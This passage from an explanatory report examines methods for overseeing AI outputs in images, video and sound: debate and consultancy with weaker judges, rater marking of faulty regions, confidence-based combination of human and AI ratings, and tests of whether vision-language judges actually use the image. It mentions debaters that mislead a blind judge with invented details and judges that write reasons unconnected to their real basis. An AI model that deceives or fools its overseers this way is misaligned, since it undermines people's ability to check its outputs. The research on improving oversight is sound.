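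On questions where the strongest model disagreed with another, the strongest model alone was right 55.0 percent of the time, while the judge was right 59.9 percent of the time with consultancy and 60.5 percent with debate. On questions where the weakest model disagreed with another, the weakest model alone was right 30.7 percent of the time, and the judge was right 46.5 percent of the time with consultancy and 59.3 percent with debate. Debate was therefore much better than consultancy when the weakest model took part, but hardly better when the strongest did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also describes tests from 2024, some on questions about images, in which debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in earlier tests where the judge couldn't see a text passage.

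The judge had about 32 billion parameters and the debaters had 7 billion, so the judge may have solved some of the mathematical questions itself once it had a description. Mathematical ability wouldn't help it decide whether a smile looks false. Adhikari and Lapata also warn that an eloquent model can mislead a blind judge by describing things that aren't in the image.

A program can catch some of these inventions. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a debate about whether a video is a scam, in which a checker compares each side's citations with the video frames and text before the judge decides. The judge also looks at the original evidence. Such a checker could reject a quote from a caption that never appeared, but it can't check whether a voice sounds insincere.

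In all of these tests with reported figures, the judge was a neural network. The founders of Sampura Research, a nonprofit that studies how people and AI can judge outputs together, say that most oversight research substitutes language models for people, partly because this is cheaper and faster. The substitution matters a great deal for perceptual judgments, because debate is supposed to improve the human judge's quick impression, and nobody can measure that improvement using a judge that has a different impression or none.

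### Marking the faulty region

For their Rich Human Feedback dataset, Liang and colleagues had raters mark the places in about 18,000 generated images that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. They then trained a model to predict the marked regions and the images' ratings. They used its predictions to select good images for further training of a generator, and to have a generator repaint the regions that people would probably mark.

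The first use worked, but it relied on predicted ratings, so it gives little evidence that the marks themselves improve generators. The scorer also agreed with people about plausibility much better than PickScore did, but this is little evidence for the marks' benefit either, because the scorer had also learned from separate plausibility ratings. To isolate the benefit of the marks, researchers would have to train two scorers on the same images and ratings, one with the marks and one without.

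Repainting uses the marked location directly. If only the hand in an image is wrong, a low score for the whole image also counts against the good light and the convincing face, while a mark on the hand shows the developer which part to change. In a video, a person could similarly mark the quarter of a second in which a cup passes through the table.

A developer can test a mark much as she would test a written reason. She could make two new versions of the portrait, repainting the marked region in one and an unmarked region of the same size in the other, and ask new raters to compare each with the original. If raters prefer the first version to the original no more often than they prefer the second, either the original rater marked the wrong place or the repair failed. A third person can look at the repainted region to help decide which.

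Overlap is a stricter measure of agreement about marks than the share of the image marked, which Eldesokey and colleagues used. Suppose two raters each mark 5 percent of the picture and half of each mark overlaps with the other. The overlap is 2.5 percent of the picture and the combined area is 7.5 percent, so:

overlap / combined area = 2.5 / 7.5 ≈ 0.33

Their agreement on size is perfect, but their agreement on location is only moderate.

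Some people who notice that something is wrong can't point to it, like the radiologists who detected a mass but clicked outside it. A form that requires a mark will therefore collect some guesses, so it should include an option such as "the whole image" or "I can't tell where". As with written reasons, raters should choose first and mark afterwards.

### Assisting raters or combining their ratings with AI's

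Another way to use AI is to let people and models judge separately and then decide whose rating to use. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving people an AI assistant. The task was to check the facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences, so the results are about text. But combining ratings doesn't require anyone to give reasons, which makes the method attractive for perceptual judgments.

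The researchers ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that answer. They kept the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used the majority answer of several people. This combination was right 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for the human majority.

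This works because the AI was weakest where it was least confident. People handled only 280 sentences, and on these the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. The overall gain was:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The researchers picked the threshold from the values that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

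Helping the raters added another two points, but only when they saw just the assistant's search results and selected quotations. These raters did better than unassisted raters, and combining their majority answers with the AI's gave 91.3 percent. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. They did much better when the assistant was right but worse when it was wrong, so they had no significant overall gain. Showing raters opposing arguments from two assistants, as in a short debate, didn't help either.

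After more practice, individual raters' accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. By then, quotations no longer improved their ratings of the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made those ratings worse. Combining separate ratings still helped.

For images, video and sound, the equivalent of showing quotations without a verdict might be enlarging a hand, slowing down a clip or playing two voices one right after the other. The rater would get better evidence and still have to decide for herself. This seems like the most promising way to help raters judge plausibility, although the fact-checking results can't show that it works.

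Combining ratings by confidence, which means asking people to rate the pairs a scorer is uncertain about, is harder to apply to these outputs. A scorer may predict a 50–50 split between two portraits because it lacks information about which one people prefer, or because people are evenly divided. Asking a few people supplies the missing information in the first case, but in the second their majority depends on who is on the panel. A developer should check which case applies by collecting many votes on some of the uncertain pairs before sending all of them to people.

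Confident mistakes are a worse problem. If a scorer rates a louder clip as better with high confidence, no person will review it, and a person might make the same mistake anyway. Sending people a random sample of confident cases would catch errors that only the scorer makes. Catching errors that people share with the scorer requires measuring the outside fact or changing one feature at a time, as in the tests with louder speech. The check on robot scorers before training also helps, because it tests for one specific confusion instead of relying on the scorer's confidence.

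### Judges that write their own reasons

A vision-language judge can produce a paragraph of reasons for every image. The artifact scorer for Janus-Pro used such a model with some success, but answering yes or no about artifacts is a narrower task than explaining a judgment. An overseer needs to know whether the judge used the image at all before relying on its reasons.

Several studies suggest that AI judges often use the image or video less than they should. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two written answers to a question about an image. The judges tended to favour the more informative answer even when they could recognise what the image showed. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) found that some video judges gave high scores to almost everything.

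*VisionQ* (2026) tested judges that compared outputs from competing computer vision methods on a named criterion, with an answer key taken from claims in the methods' own papers. Six judges' accuracy fell close to chance when the images were blank, so they were getting useful information from the pictures. But they kept 86 to 97 percent of their accuracy when the question asked only which output was better overall. A judge may therefore choose the picture that looks more polished, then write a paragraph about sharp edges because the question mentioned them.

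*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines a common test of whether a judge uses the image. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40 and a written argument gives its value as 60. The tester redraws the bar at 60 without changing the text, which makes the argument true. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge may have ignored the chart, or it may have looked at the chart and missed the edit.

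To distinguish these cases, the researchers added a second test on the unedited chart. They gave the judge a correct argument and one with the false value, and counted how often the correct one scored higher. A judge that can't see the chart should do so no more than half the time. If we assume that the verdict depends only on whether the value the judge reads matches the text, the share of edits it missed is:

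missed edits = detection rate on the original − rate at which the edit changes the verdict

If a judge detects the false value in 65 percent of cases but changes its verdict after 40 percent of the edits, then in about 25 percent of cases it missed an edit it should have been able to read. The full calculation also accounts for the rare verdicts that changed when the tester saved the image again without editing it.

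Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of images. On the two larger sets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and image set, the usual test gave a score low enough to suggest the judge ignored the image, while the detection rate was above half. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-Vision on a set of 22 science questions, where it detected every false claim on the original images but never responded to the edits.

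The researchers call all six cases certified false alarms, which is too strong. They don't give margins of error for the detection rates, and judges that saw only the text sometimes scored as high as 64 percent. A rate just above 50 percent could be luck. The Llama case is much better supported, since guessing would almost never give 22 correct answers out of 22.

The study also does not establish why judges missed the edits. Larger changes did not work better for three of the four judges tested, so the changes were probably not just too small to notice. The judges may have registered the new value and still followed the text. Neither test predicted which judges would choose well among several candidate answers. On charts, the judges picked a visually wrong answer between 11 and 71 percent of the time, and one of the judges that responded best to edits picked a wrong one 42 percent of the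 time.

Eight of the nine judges were a generation behind the best models when the researchers tested them. The newest, Gemini-3.5-Flash, had the highest average on both tests, so some of these weaknesses may be shrinking. The tests remain useful, but only for details with a definite true value. A tester can make a claim about a bar's height false by redrawing the bar at 60, but to make "his eyes look lifeless" false, she would first have to ask people whether the new eyes look alive.

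Judging long video also requires finding the right moment. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) built a test from seven collections of about 100 hours of video each. Each of its 630 items has a question about two distant scenes and two answers that differ in visual details missing from the transcript, such as a colour or a gesture. The best of 17 judges, Gemini-3.7-Flash, chose the better answer 75.4 percent of the time. On a sample of 152 items, people agreed with the intended answer 93.0 percent of the time.

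The comparison probably exaggerates people's advantage, because the human check cost about $4.70 per item, and annotators could hardly have watched 100 hours of video for that amount. The researchers had also removed items that two weaker models both got right. Still, three judges specially trained to evaluate responses scored no better than chance, even though two had been trained specifically on short videos.

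Islam and Song inspected 100 items that the four strongest judges had got wrong:

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The search never found the deciding scene | 61% |
| The search found the scene, but the selected frames missed the moment | 15% |
| The judge had the evidence and reasoned badly | 16% |
| The judge had the right frame and misread it | 6% |
| The intended answer was probably wrong | 2% |

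In about three quarters of these errors, the judge never received the evidence, and more written reasoning couldn't supply it. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 51.7 to 59.2 percent when it reasoned a little before answering, but reached only 59.7 percent at the longest reasoning setting. Sharper frames also made little difference.

Frame selection matters just as much for judging generated video or a robot. The judges in this test received two frames from each 30-second stretch that the search selected. If the frames are 15 seconds apart, a one-second fault will appear in one of them only about 7 percent of the time. A person who watches the whole stretch is much more likely to feel that something was wrong, even if she can't say what. If she notes roughly when she felt it, a developer can send the judge every frame from those few seconds.
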